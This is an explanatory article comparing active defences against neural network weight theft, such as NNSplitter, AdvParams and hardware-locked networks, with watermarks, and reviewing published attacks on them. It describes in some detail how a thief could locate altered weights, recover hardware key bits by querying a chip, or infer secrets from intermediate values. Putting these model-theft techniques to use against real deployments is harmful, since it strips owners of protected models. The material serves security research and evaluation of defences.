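# Active defences that make stolen network weights useless, compared with watermarks and fingerprints

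## What a thief of network weights holds, and two ways to respond

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a large collection of numbers, called its weights. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights are stored in an ordinary file, and anyone who copies it can normally run the network as well as the company that paid for the training. Engineers have responded with two kinds of defence. An active defence changes the network, or how its owner deploys it, so that a copy performs badly unless the user supplies a secret such as a key or a set of original values. A passive defence, such as a watermark or fingerprint, leaves the copy working but helps the owner prove where it came from.

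### Why the file is the product

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, puts the result through a simple fixed function and passes it to the next layer. The architecture is the number and arrangement of the layers. Networks vary widely in size. ResNet-18, an image classifier common in experiments on model theft, has about 11 million weights. The language model Llama-3-8B takes up 8 gigabytes even in a compressed format, and GPT-4 runs to terabytes, by an estimate that the research organisation RAND (2024) cites.

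According to RAND, someone who steals a large language model's weights still needs its architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time of RAND's report. The thief skips the training data, the research and the training run itself, for which RAND gives reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copied models also run in practice. *NeuroDeX* (2025), reviewing earlier work, reports that DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from mobile apps, successfully executed 82.73% of them.

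Many owners start with a public parent model, an openly available network that someone else has trained at great expense, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on a small amount of their own data. This gives them a valuable private model, which this research calls the victim model, at low cost. A thief with a damaged copy can fine-tune it on a few hundred labelled examples to try to recover its accuracy. The thief can also download the same public parent, which usually resembles the victim model closely, and use it as a guide to what the missing or altered weights should be.

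### Three ways to get at a model

The user of a phone or computer that runs a model is in the strongest position, because the weights are already on a machine the user controls. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese markets and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) shipped their models without protection. Encryption did not help the others much, since a phone has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. The team reported extracting models from 66% of the protected apps by running them and searching memory for the decrypted models, a technique they describe as unsophisticated. Eighteen of the distinct models they recovered were in use across 347 apps.

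Large vendors leave weights readable as well. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, gathered 1,137 model files and bundles that Apple ships in its operating systems, most of them from firmware images that anyone can download. They found learned weights in plain form in 368. The count is slightly uncertain, because 43 of the 281 raw weight files passed the test for readable numbers only on samples in which every value was the same. Apple seals the system volume, which protects the files from alteration but not from being read.

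An intruder who copies weights from a server, by contrast, takes something the owner never meant to hand over. Ordinary security can help prevent this because weights, unlike research know-how, are a single digital object that an organisation can keep on a few guarded machines (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). Once the file is out, whether through a break-in or an insider's leak, the owner cannot recall it. By RAND's count in 2024, this had already happened to at least one leading model, and a second case was debatable. The press reports RAND cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

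A customer of an online service doesn't hold the network's weights and can only send queries and read the answers, but those answers can be used as training data. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the customer collects the service's predictions and trains a substitute on them. Researchers call this substitute a surrogate model, and use the same name for any network that a thief builds to stand in for the victim model, including one pieced together from stolen weights.

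These settings differ in what the thief can observe. An intruder who copies a file has a snapshot and may never see the network run properly. A device user can watch the model run for months, record everything that passes through unprotected memory, and send it queries as freely as any customer. A defence that makes a stolen file useless may therefore still fail on a phone. A defence of the weights does not apply in the customer's case, since no weights leave the server.

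### The same classifier, marked or broken

The owner of a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 93.07% accuracy might defend it passively by also training it to give odd, prearranged answers to a few dozen secret images. A thief who copies this network has a classifier that is right about 93% of the time. If the thief sells access to it, the owner can send the secret images to the service, count the prearranged answers and argue that no independent network would produce them.

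An active defence makes the stolen copy itself perform poorly. In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) changed 275 of the weights in the same 93.07% classifier and stored the information needed to undo the changes in protected hardware. Without that information, the network's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, and it returned to 93.07% when the information was available.

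In *Turn Passive to Active*, a survey of active schemes, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that the aim is to give authorised users the model's normal performance and everyone else extremely low performance or no use of the model at all. They add that most published work on protecting models is passive and begins to help only after the theft. That criticism is fair, and a passive defence helps even then only if the owner finds the copy and can persuade a court or a hosting company to act. An active defence needs no court, but if the thief manages to repair the network, nothing in the scheme itself identifies the result as stolen. An owner could reasonably want both, because they protect against different losses.

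### Trusted hardware and its limits

When the thief owns the device, active defences usually keep the secret in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are the best-known examples.

TrustZone, which is widespread on phones, runs the processor in either a secure or a non-secure state. The ordinary operating system and apps run in the non-secure state. A memory controller keeps up to eight continuous regions of memory secure and blocks non-secure software from reading them. Software can switch states only through a special instruction that calls a small, privileged monitor program. Even a user with full control of the operating system therefore cannot simply read a secret in a secure region.

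Most studies of model protection assume that this isolation works, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer a secret indirectly from signals such as timing. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also excludes physical attacks on the memory chips, because TrustZone does not encrypt their contents. A finding that a scheme is secure therefore applies only if the hardware is not breached.

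Limited memory is one obstacle to hiding an entire network inside a TEE. Zhou, Luo and colleagues put the secure memory available to trusted applications at about 10 megabytes. ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, needs about 45 megabytes at the usual four bytes per weight. Phones have at most about 24 gigabytes of memory, so permanently reserving 8 of them for Llama-3-8B would leave too little for everything else on the device.

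The other obstacle is speed. Networks run fast on graphics processors (GPUs) and on the neural processors in newer phones, but both normally sit outside the TEE, so the protected software can use only the main processor. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite slowdowns of up to about 50 times for networks that run wholly inside a TEE. On the main processor of the Arm board that Wang and colleagues used, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt before it could begin to answer.

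These overheads explain why so many schemes hide only a small secret and leave most of the computation exposed, but they can be reduced. Wang and colleagues built a system that lets the TEE use the phone's neural processor and loads the weights as the computation proceeds. It lengthened the wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3% on average, depending on the model and the test, compared with a similarly optimised system outside the TEE.

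### Two reference accuracies

Experiments place a thief's success on a scale between two accuracies. The white-box reference is the accuracy a thief reaches when the true weights are fully exposed. The black-box reference is the accuracy a thief reaches without seeing any protected weights, using only public models and a little labelled data. No defence of the weights can be expected to push the thief below the black-box reference, because a thief can still query the working model, label some data with its answers and train an imitation even if the weights are perfectly hidden.

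To get the black-box figure, experimenters usually fine-tune the public parent model on the labelled data a thief is assumed to have, about 1% of the original training set. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, did this for ten combinations of network and task and got 62.51% on average, against 91.11% for a thief with the true weights. They count an attack as successful if the surrogate model comes within five percentage points of the victim model.

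The averages hide a wide spread:

| Network and task | Chance | Black-box reference | White-box reference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 19.88% | 95.91% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ViT-Base, photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 68.44% | 90.44% | Zhou, Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 50% | 51.17% | 94.14% | Zhou, Li and colleagues |
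| Qwen2.5-0.5B, whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 33% | 66.41% | 84.38% | Zhou, Li and colleagues |

On the sentiment task, a thief with only the public parent and 1% of the data does no better than chance, so nearly all the value lies in the owner's weights. On the sentence-pair task, the same small language model scores 66.41% without the stolen weights, so a perfect defence would protect only the 18 points between that and the owner's score.

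Papers often report the thief's accuracy divided by the black-box reference, but these ratios can't be compared reliably across studies. Complete theft is 1.46 times the black-box reference in the averages of Zhou, Li and colleagues and 4.28 times in those of Zhang and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the much lower black-box accuracies in the older study, which used smaller image classifiers. A safer measure is how much of the gap between the black-box reference and complete theft an attack closes. If those references are 62.51% and 91.11%, a surrogate with 90% accuracy has closed about 96% of the gap.

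The black-box reference is also only an estimate. Zhou, Li and colleagues call theirs an empirical reference point and disclaim any formal guarantee. A thief with more labelled data or a better public model to start from would raise it, and it should rise anyway as public models improve. A defence can appear to beat the reference when a thief's attempt to use the obfuscated weights (the altered ones left where a thief can read them) ends below the black-box figure. That shows only that the altered weights were a bad starting point for that attack, and a sensible thief would discard them and start from the public parent.

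### What an active scheme has to do

In the *NNSplitter* paper, Zhou, Luo and colleagues set out five requirements for active schemes:

- Effectiveness: the obfuscated weights perform badly when a thief runs them, ideally no better than chance.
- Efficiency: the secret takes up as little protected memory as possible.
- Integrity: legitimate users keep the accuracy of the original network.
- Resilience: a thief cannot win back the lost accuracy with reasonable effort, for instance by fine-tuning.
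- Stealth: the altered weights look like ordinary ones, so that a thief cannot pick them out.

An experimenter can assess effectiveness, efficiency and integrity with a few measurements on the finished network. Resilience and stealth are harder to assess because the results depend on which attacks someone has thought to try. Zhou, Li and colleagues complain that designers in this field tend to show that a few obvious attacks fail and then declare the scheme secure. The 10% accuracy of the altered ResNet-18 measures effectiveness, not resilience, because the thief has not tried to repair that copy. The copy's accuracy after attempted repairs is the figure to compare with the two references.

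## NNSplitter: changing a few hundred weights and hiding the originals

A trained network can lose nearly all its accuracy after a few dozen changes to the right weights. *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used this as an active defence two years before NNSplitter. Its algorithm runs 300 labelled images through the network and computes the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Working on one layer at a time, the algorithm picks the weight with the steepest gradient and moves it in the direction that increases the loss, by 7% of the gap between the layer's largest and smallest weights. It clips the result to the layer's normal range and repeats until the loss passes a threshold. The positions and sizes of the changes are kept secret. In a classifier for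 Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, 23 changes among 329,677 weights cut accuracy from 91.01% to 10.36%. A traffic-sign classifier with 23.4 million weights fell from 94.85% to 6.94% after 48 changes. An authorised user can restore the original network by subtracting the changes, which needs no special hardware, but the restored weights are then readable in ordinary memory.

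NNSplitter, by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, leaves the altered weights in ordinary memory permanently and has the TEE correct the results of the computation rather than the weights, so the device never holds a complete set of correct weights outside protected hardware. The scheme works on an already trained network without retraining it. The owner chooses the changes once, before the network ships.

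### Only weights near one value may change

To undo a change, the TEE needs to know where it is and what the weight used to be. Storing both facts for every changed weight would roughly double the secret. NNSplitter avoids this by changing only weights that were almost equal in the first place. The owner fixes a constant c and a small tolerance ε, and a weight w may change only if

|w − c| ≤ ε.

Every original then lies within ε of c, so the TEE can store c once and use it in place of them all.

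Zhou, Luo and colleagues set c to the average of the layers' median weights. Many of a layer's weights lie near its median, so most layers have some weights close to c and the changes can spread through the whole network. The researchers then look for an ε small enough that the network keeps its accuracy even when c replaces every weight within ε of it. This ε has to be smaller when c is close to the overall median, because more weights lie near c and replacing them all with one number loses more precision. In the ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 images, c is −0.0012 and ε is 0.00008, so only weights between −0.00128 and −0.00112 may change. Across networks, ε ranges from 0.00003 to 0.004.

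### Training in reverse

Ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce the loss. NNSplitter uses the same kind of optimisation to raise it. Among the eligible weights, it searches for the set of changes Δ that minimises

−L(W + Δ) + λ‖Δ‖₀,

where W stands for the original weights, L(W + Δ) is the loss of the altered network on training images, and ‖Δ‖₀ is the number of weights that change. Because of the minus sign, a high loss gives a low total. The factor λ is the price of each additional change, and a higher price leads to fewer changes.

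To make the changes hard to detect, NNSplitter requires each altered weight to stay between 0.95 times the network's smallest weight, which is negative, and 0.95 times its largest. AdvParams sets its limits layer by layer, whereas NNSplitter's formula uses the extremes of the whole network. Layers can differ in how widely their weights spread, so a value could fall within NNSplitter's limits and still stand out in its own layer. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that the limits keep the changes hidden, but the only attack they ran based on weight size also used a single range for the whole network.

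### A controller that learns which filters to damage

Even with a penalty on each change, the optimisation would change too many of the network's millions of weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues therefore restrict it to a few filters per layer. A filter is the group of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output, for example a map of where a certain kind of edge appears in a picture. Some filters matter much more than others, and each changed weight reduces accuracy more in an important filter. There are too many combinations of filters to try them all.

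A second, smaller network, the controller, learns which filters to alter by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. For each layer, the controller assigns a probability to every filter, and the program uses these probabilities to draw one or more filters. The optimisation then alters eligible weights in those filters only. The program measures the damaged network's accuracy on held-out images, and the controller's reward R is the negative of that accuracy.

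The reward is not a smooth function of the choices, so the controller cannot learn from it by ordinary gradient descent. Zhou, Luo and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that needs only the probabilities of the choices and the rewards that followed. After m trials it adjusts the controller to minimise

−(1/m) Σⱼ Σₜ log π(aₜ) · (Rⱼ − b),

where π(aₜ) is the probability the controller gave to its t-th choice of filter, Rⱼ is the reward of trial j, and b is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose recent trials left the network with 40% accuracy on average, so that b is −0.40. A trial that leaves it with 15% has a reward of −0.15, which is 0.25 better than average, and the update makes its filters more likely next time. A trial that leaves it with 60% has a reward of −0.60, and the update makes its filters less likely. The loop stops when the accuracy no longer falls.

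To measure what the controller contributes, Zhou, Luo and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of filters and kept the rest of the method the same. With random filters, they had to change between 26% and 125% more weights to reduce the networks' accuracy to chance. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random selection took about 499 changes instead of 275, an increase of 81%.

### Correcting the outputs at run time

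When a legitimate user runs the network, the ordinary processor or GPU computes each layer with the obfuscated weights. Most output channels are right, but those that depend on altered filters are wrong, and the TEE corrects them.

Suppose a layer has one output, two inputs of 1 and 2, and original weights of 0.3 and −0.00105. The correct output is 0.3 × 1 − 0.00105 × 2 = 0.2979. If NNSplitter has changed the second weight to 0.9, the GPU returns 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1. The TEE holds the position of the changed weight and a constant, c = −0.001, that approximates its original value. The error in the weight is therefore 0.9 − c = 0.901. The TEE multiplies this by the input, 2, and subtracts the product, 1.802, from the GPU's answer. The result is 0.298, which is off by 0.0001 because c differs slightly from the original weight.

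Zhou, Li and colleagues generalise this by writing the obfuscated weights as W + S, where S is a matrix with very few non-zero entries. The TEE subtracts the input multiplied by S, so its work grows with the number of changed weights rather than the size of the layer.

### The size of the secret

The largest networks tested are versions of VGG-11, a classifier with about 28 million weights. In the version that classifies Fashion-MNIST images, changing 300 weights cuts accuracy from 93.73% to 10.23%. The secret then consists of 300 positions and the value c.

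Each position is a whole number up to 28.14 million and takes 25 bits to store, since 24 bits can distinguish only 16.8 million positions. Three hundred positions take 7,500 bits, or 938 bytes. The constant c adds 4 bytes at the usual precision, for a total of about 942 bytes. The full network takes about 113 megabytes, far more than the 10 or so available to trusted applications.

Storing each original value separately would bring the secret to about 2.1 kilobytes, which would still fit into 10 megabytes thousands of times over. On ResNet-18, the controller saves 224 positions of 24 bits each, or 672 bytes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues point out that a smaller secret lets more protected models share a device, but at these sizes memory would hardly ever be the constraint. A TEE with 10 megabytes has room for about three million positions, so the owner could change far more weights than NNSplitter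 does, though each run would then need more correction work.

### Accuracy with and without the secret

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested three kinds of network on each of three image datasets, using trained weights that others had published online. Random guessing would be 10% accurate on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% accurate on CIFAR-100. For comparison, they changed the same number of weights at random positions, using the same optimisation to make those changes as harmful as possible.

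| Images | Network | Weights (millions) | Weights changed | Original accuracy | After NNSplitter | After changes at random positions | With the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG-11 | 28.14 | 313 | 93.73% | 10.00% | 92.90% | 93.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 231 | 93.71% | 10.00% | 92.03% | 93.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MobileNet-v2 | 2.24 | 340 | 93.97% | 10.00% | 86.41% | 93.97% |
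| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 28.15 | 876 | 92.39% | 10.78% | 91.42% | 92.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 275 | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% | 93.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2 | 2.24 | 835 | 93.91% | 10.48% | 78.18% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 9.80 | 782 | 70.50% | 1.34% | 64.34% | 70.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 0.28 | 96 | 68.28% | 1.31% | 56.35% | 68.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-v2 | 2.25 | 447 | 74.29% | 1.00% | 50.92% | 74.28% |

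Every obfuscated copy performs at or very near chance. With the secret, seven of the nine networks return to their original accuracy, and the other two lose 0.01 percentage points.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which weights are changed. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, changing 275 randomly chosen weights lowers accuracy by less than two points. Random changes do more damage to small networks. They lower the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 MobileNet-v2 by more than 23 points, though the network is still far more accurate than random guessing.

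All nine networks are image classifiers, and the largest has about 28 million weights. The paper has no results for language models. It also gives no running times, so the tests show that the correction restores accuracy but not how fast a phone could apply it.

### The designers' own attacks

Zhou, Luo and colleagues assume that the thief has the architecture and all the obfuscated weights but only a little training data. They reason that someone with plenty of data could train a competitive network without stealing one. They tried two kinds of repair under this assumption.

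Norm clipping, the simpler repair, relies on the altered weights having started close to zero and ended up large. The thief multiplies the network's smallest and largest weights by a fraction t to get new limits, then moves every weight outside them to the nearest limit. As t falls, accuracy first rises because clipping catches more of the altered weights, then drops because it also starts to damage normal weights. At the best t, accuracy stayed below 50% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

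That is a mediocre result for the thief, but clipping is crude. It leaves an altered weight at the edge of the permitted range when its proper value is close to c, so even the clipped weights remain wrong. The early rise in accuracy shows that a thief can identify at least some of the altered weights by their size. The thief could expect to do better by replacing the suspect weights with c than by clipping them, but Zhou, Luo and colleagues do not report trying this.

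The other attack they tested was fine-tuning, in which they gave the thief between 1% and 10% of the training images and ran five trials at each size on the three VGG-11 networks. Accuracy generally improved with more data. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set (5,000 images), fine-tuning raised the obfuscated VGG-11's accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original network.

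Two comparisons help explain why the stolen model's accuracy did not recover further. VGG-11's normalisation layers adjust each channel using a stored scale and bias. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues reset all 5,504 of these scales and biases and left the other weights alone, accuracy fell to 13.77%, but the same fine-tuning brought it back to 59.15%. NNSplitter changed 876 weights and kept the thief's accuracy after fine-tuning about ten points lower.

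NNSplitter also tests confining the changes to a single layer, with the same number of secrets. Changing the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two points, and fine-tuning brought the network close to its original accuracy. Changing the first layer did as much damage as the full scheme, but fine-tuning with 10% of the data also undid that damage. This is good evidence for spreading the changes across layers.

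How much accuracy a thief recovers by fine-tuning depends on how long the training runs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues give the amount of data but not the learning rate or the number of passes through it. In the equivalent test in AdvParams, Xue, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their altered Fashion-MNIST classifier on a tenth of the test set. Its accuracy was 11.06% after 10 passes, 44.02% after 90 and 51.14% after 100. The traffic-sign classifier rose from 33.52% to 61.66% over the same period. Neither had levelled off when the experiment stopped, so a thief who kept training could recover more.

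### A missing comparison

A thief with 5,000 labelled images could also ignore the stolen file and train a new network on those images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues do not compare their fine-tuned copy with a network trained from scratch on the same data. Without this black-box baseline, it is unclear from the 48.75% alone whether the stolen weights were of any use.

In *SubZeroCore*, Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16, a deeper relative of VGG-11, from random starting weights on 10% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from about 42% to about 75%, depending on the method that selected the images. An accuracy of 48.75% is towards the bottom of that range, but the comparison is rough because the network is different and the selection methods choose from the full set of 50,000 images, which a thief would not have.

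If a proper comparison also showed that fine-tuning the stolen copy worked no better than starting from random weights, a weak fine-tuning attack would be a likelier explanation than NNSplitter having made the file worthless. The stolen copy differs from a classifier with 92% accuracy in only 876 of its 28.15 million weights, so a repair that does no better than starting afresh has made almost no use of the unchanged weights.

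### Almost every weight is still readable

NNSplitter alters 0.002% of the weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The thief has all the others at full precision but does not know which weights were altered.

The secret consists of c and the positions of the changed weights, and nearly all the protection comes from the positions. A thief who knows the published method can closely approximate c from the stolen copy, because c is the average of the layers' medians and a few hundred changes among millions of weights barely move a median.

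The number of ways to choose 300 weights out of 28.14 million has more than 1,600 digits, so nobody will find the right set by blind guessing. A nearly correct key to a good cipher is as useless as a wrong one, but NNSplitter's secret does not have this property. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that fewer changes do less damage, which suggests that a thief who restores some of the weights gets some of the accuracy back. The thief can search step by step and keep the changes that improve accuracy.

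A thief could search for the changes filter by filter, since the controller concentrates them in chosen filters. VGG-11 has 5,504 normalisation numbers, two per channel, which implies 2,752 convolutional filters, and its fully connected layers add several thousand more. The thief could switch off each filter in turn and check the result on a few hundred labelled images, which would take a modest amount of computing. This is an inference from the design, and it might not work so simply because the damage is in every layer. Removing one bad filter could leave accuracy at 10%, and the thief would then have to watch for smaller improvements in the loss.

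Xue, Wu and colleagues tested AdvParams against a thief who has the altered network and the full description of the algorithm but not the secret. The thief repeats the algorithm's steps to find likely targets and subtracts the change it would have made to each. This raised the accuracy of the three networks to 56.28%, 62.03% and 63.92%, recovering between 57% and 65% of what they had lost. Xue, Wu and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, but a scheme is not very robust if a thief who knows the algorithm can recover more than half of the lost accuracy.

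Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that defences which rank weights by gradient, as AdvParams does, let a thief find the changed weights by inspecting gradients. They say NNSplitter resists this because it optimises all the changes together instead of picking them greedily one by one. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by rerunning their own method to look for the changed weights.

A thief may also have the public parent model. An altered weight that began near zero and now sits near the edge of the range will usually differ from its counterpart in the parent by much more than fine-tuning would explain. Zhou, Luo and colleagues used published weights directly for all nine test networks, with no separate private versions, so their experiments could not measure how much a parent model helps. In 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues used a parent model to attack NNSplitter. Their surrogate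 models averaged 90.54% accuracy, close to the white-box reference.

### What the device's user can watch

The thief considered so far has only a copy of the file, but the user of a phone can also watch the network run. After the TEE corrects a layer's output, the next layer needs it as input, and most of that layer's arithmetic happens outside the TEE. Unless the TEE disguises the corrected values, they must pass through memory that the user can read.

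Zhou, Luo and colleagues do not settle whether it does. They write that the TEE corrects the errors in specific output channels and that most of the computation stays in ordinary memory. They otherwise follow the TEE implementation of an earlier system, ShadowNet, "without delving into the technical details". Their description of the scheme does not mention disguising the corrected outputs.

If the values came back undisguised, the user could probably find the altered weights with school algebra. This attack is an inference from the published design, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues did not test it. The user would record the input to a layer, compute the uncorrected output from the readable weights, and compare it with the corrected output. Channels where the two match would come from unaltered filters. In the other channels, the difference would be the sum of each altered weight's error multiplied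 by its input.

In the example with two inputs, the inputs 1 and 2 gave an uncorrected output of 2.1 and a corrected one of 0.298, but the gap of 1.802 does not reveal which weight was altered. If the next inputs are 3 and 1, the uncorrected output is 1.8 and the corrected one is 0.899, a gap of 0.901. The gap halved along with the second input, whereas an error in the first weight would have made it triple. The second weight is therefore the altered one, and its error is 0.901. The user now knows the weight's position and can subtract the error to recover its original value.

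For a filter with 512 inputs, 512 sufficiently different observations determine every weight, and fewer should be enough if only a handful of weights are wrong. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every point of an image, so a single image supplies hundreds of observations. Neighbouring points resemble each other, however, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated points would.

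The next layer receives its input only after a nonlinear step, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so destroys part of the evidence. A user who can run the network as often as they like can compensate by using more images.

*ShadowNet* itself (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap by keeping the nonlinear steps inside the TEE and adding fresh random numbers to the values that pass between layers on every run. The GPU computes on the disguised values, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the random numbers, which it has calculated in advance. The user sees only the network's input and final output undisguised.

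The protection adds substantially to memory use and running time. For MobileNets, a family of small classifiers designed for phones, the data for the disguise takes up 37 megabytes, more than twice the 17 megabytes of the network's main weights. Refreshing it takes about 200 milliseconds per image, and the whole system adds 284 milliseconds, or 183%, to the running time on the main processor. Sun and colleagues also had to raise the memory reserved for the TEE from 16 to 64 megabytes.

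NNSplitter would not need the part of ShadowNet's machinery that disguises the weights. But if it adopted the protection for the values between layers, the TEE would have to handle megabytes of random numbers for each image, compared with a secret of under a kilobyte. Without that protection, a user who watches the network run can probably work out the secret.

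## Networks trained to fail without a key

NNSplitter damages a finished network and hides a record of the damage. Other schemes introduce a secret key during training, so the finished weights give good answers only with the key. The owner can then publish the weights and control who gets the key.

### One sign for each locked neuron

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which keeps the key in a chip. The owner chooses a key, trains the network with it and posts the weights on a public model-sharing site. Anyone can download the weights, but only customers whose hardware contains the key get good results.

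Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, set out the mechanism. HPNN selects some of the neurons between the network's input and its output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a fixed number called the bias and passes the sum to ReLU. For a selected neuron, the chip first computes

z = (−1)ᴷ (w · x + b),

where x is the list of inputs, w the weights, b the bias and K one bit of the key. If K is 0, the sum stays as it is. If K is 1, it changes sign.

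Suppose a neuron should output 1 for the inputs 2 and 1. With K = 0, training could reach this with weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.25, since 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. With K = 1, training has to reach the negatives of these numbers, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.25. These give −1, which the chip turns into 1. On an ordinary processor the sum stays at −1, ReLU replaces it with 0, and the next layer receives 0 instead of 1.

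*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes the training as key-dependent backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the loss, passes through the sign changes in HPNN, so the weights adapt to them. According to *RBNN* (2021), one drawback is that the owner has to know the key before training starts. This may be avoidable. In the formula, changing the sign of a neuron's sum is the same as multiplying its weights and bias by −1, so an owner could train an ordinary network and negate the weights and biases of the selected neurons afterwards. A thief who learns the key could negate them back and run the network on any machine.

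Chakraborty and colleagues found that accuracy without the key dropped by 73.22% to 80.17%, depending on the network and dataset, which leaves a ten-class classifier close to useless.

The scheme needs somewhere safe to keep the key, which *RBNN* argues cheap and mid-range devices may not have. *RBNN* instead proposes deriving a key from tiny manufacturing differences in the device's memory chip, so that no secret has to be stored.

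### Recovering the key from a working chip

The owner of a licensed chip cannot read the key but can feed the chip any input and see the output. Li and colleagues worked out the key from these outputs, using the published weights and no training data.

Their attack exploits the kink in ReLU. A neuron's output stays at zero while its sum is negative and rises once the sum is positive. The attacker first finds an input at which the sum is exactly zero. For a neuron in the first layer, the published weights are enough to find one, because zero stays zero when its sign changes. In the example above, the inputs 0 and 1 give 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. With the published formula, raising the second input to 1.1 gives 0.025, and lowering it to 0.9 gives −0.025. If the chip's answer changes only when the sum goes up, K is 0. If it changes only when the sum goes down, the chip is reversing the sign, so K is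 1.

The attacker has to change one neuron's sum without changing the others in its layer, and finds a suitable change to the input by solving linear equations. Sums in later layers depend on the key bits of earlier ones, so the attack works forward from the first layer. The equations often have no solution where a layer is wider than one before it. For those layers, Li and colleagues treat each unknown bit as an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and train these numbers until the network's outputs match the chip's. They then check the bits against the next layer. If the bits are right, the kinks of that layer's neurons appear in the chip's output at the points calculated from the guessed key. If not, the program flips the least certain bits and tries again.

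The attack recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. The largest key for each network gave these results, with the wrong-key accuracy averaged over 16 random keys:

| Network | Images | Key bits | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy with wrong keys | Queries to the chip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
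| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

The lock hardly worked on the two larger networks. A thief who guesses a key at random gets 94.9% accuracy from the ResNet-18 and therefore has no need to attack the lock. The lock probably has so little effect because 196 locked neurons are a very small share of a network that size, whereas the 128 locked in the two-layer network are 40% of its 320 neurons. Chakraborty and colleagues report much larger drops in accuracy, presumably because they locked many more neurons.

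The tests therefore show that the method works on small, heavily locked networks and on large, lightly locked ones. The number of queries it would need on a large, heavily locked network is uncertain. Going from 128 to 196 bits on the ResNet-18 more than quadrupled the number of queries, from 28,096 to 122,744.

Li and colleagues expect variants of the lock to fail in the same way, including those that use another arithmetic operation, alter a single weight or place the key in convolutional layers. They suggest tying the key to the chip's arithmetic units, so that each key bit affects more of the computation. Pasquini (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, had already extracted key bits with limited effort from a different key-based network, designed to withstand malicious attacks rather than theft.

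An intruder who has copied the published file but owns no licensed chip cannot make these queries and has to retrain. Chakraborty and colleagues report that HPNN resists fine-tuning. Li and colleagues restate the finding as showing that repairing the network from a random wrong key takes more computation than training a new one. This is good evidence that HPNN protects against a thief who retrains the weights blindly. A thief who knows the design would probably keep the weights and look for the signs, since learning one bit per locked neuron is much easier than relearning the weights.

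A partly correct key also restores some of the accuracy, which makes such a search easier. When Li and colleagues used only training to find the 128 key bits in LeNet, they got 85.9% of them right, and the network reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 16.4% with random keys. They trained against the chip's outputs. Labelled examples might work instead, though nobody in these studies tried them.

The weak point matters more because each published file has a single key. Every licensed chip has to hold that key, so a customer who recovers it can unlock the network for everybody.

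### Scales and biases computed from a passport

In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019), Fan, Ng and Chan wanted to stop a rival from claiming someone else's network with a forged watermark. They argued that forgery is easy because a network's accuracy does not depend on which mark a claimant presents. They therefore made accuracy depend on the mark, and one version of their method works as an active defence.

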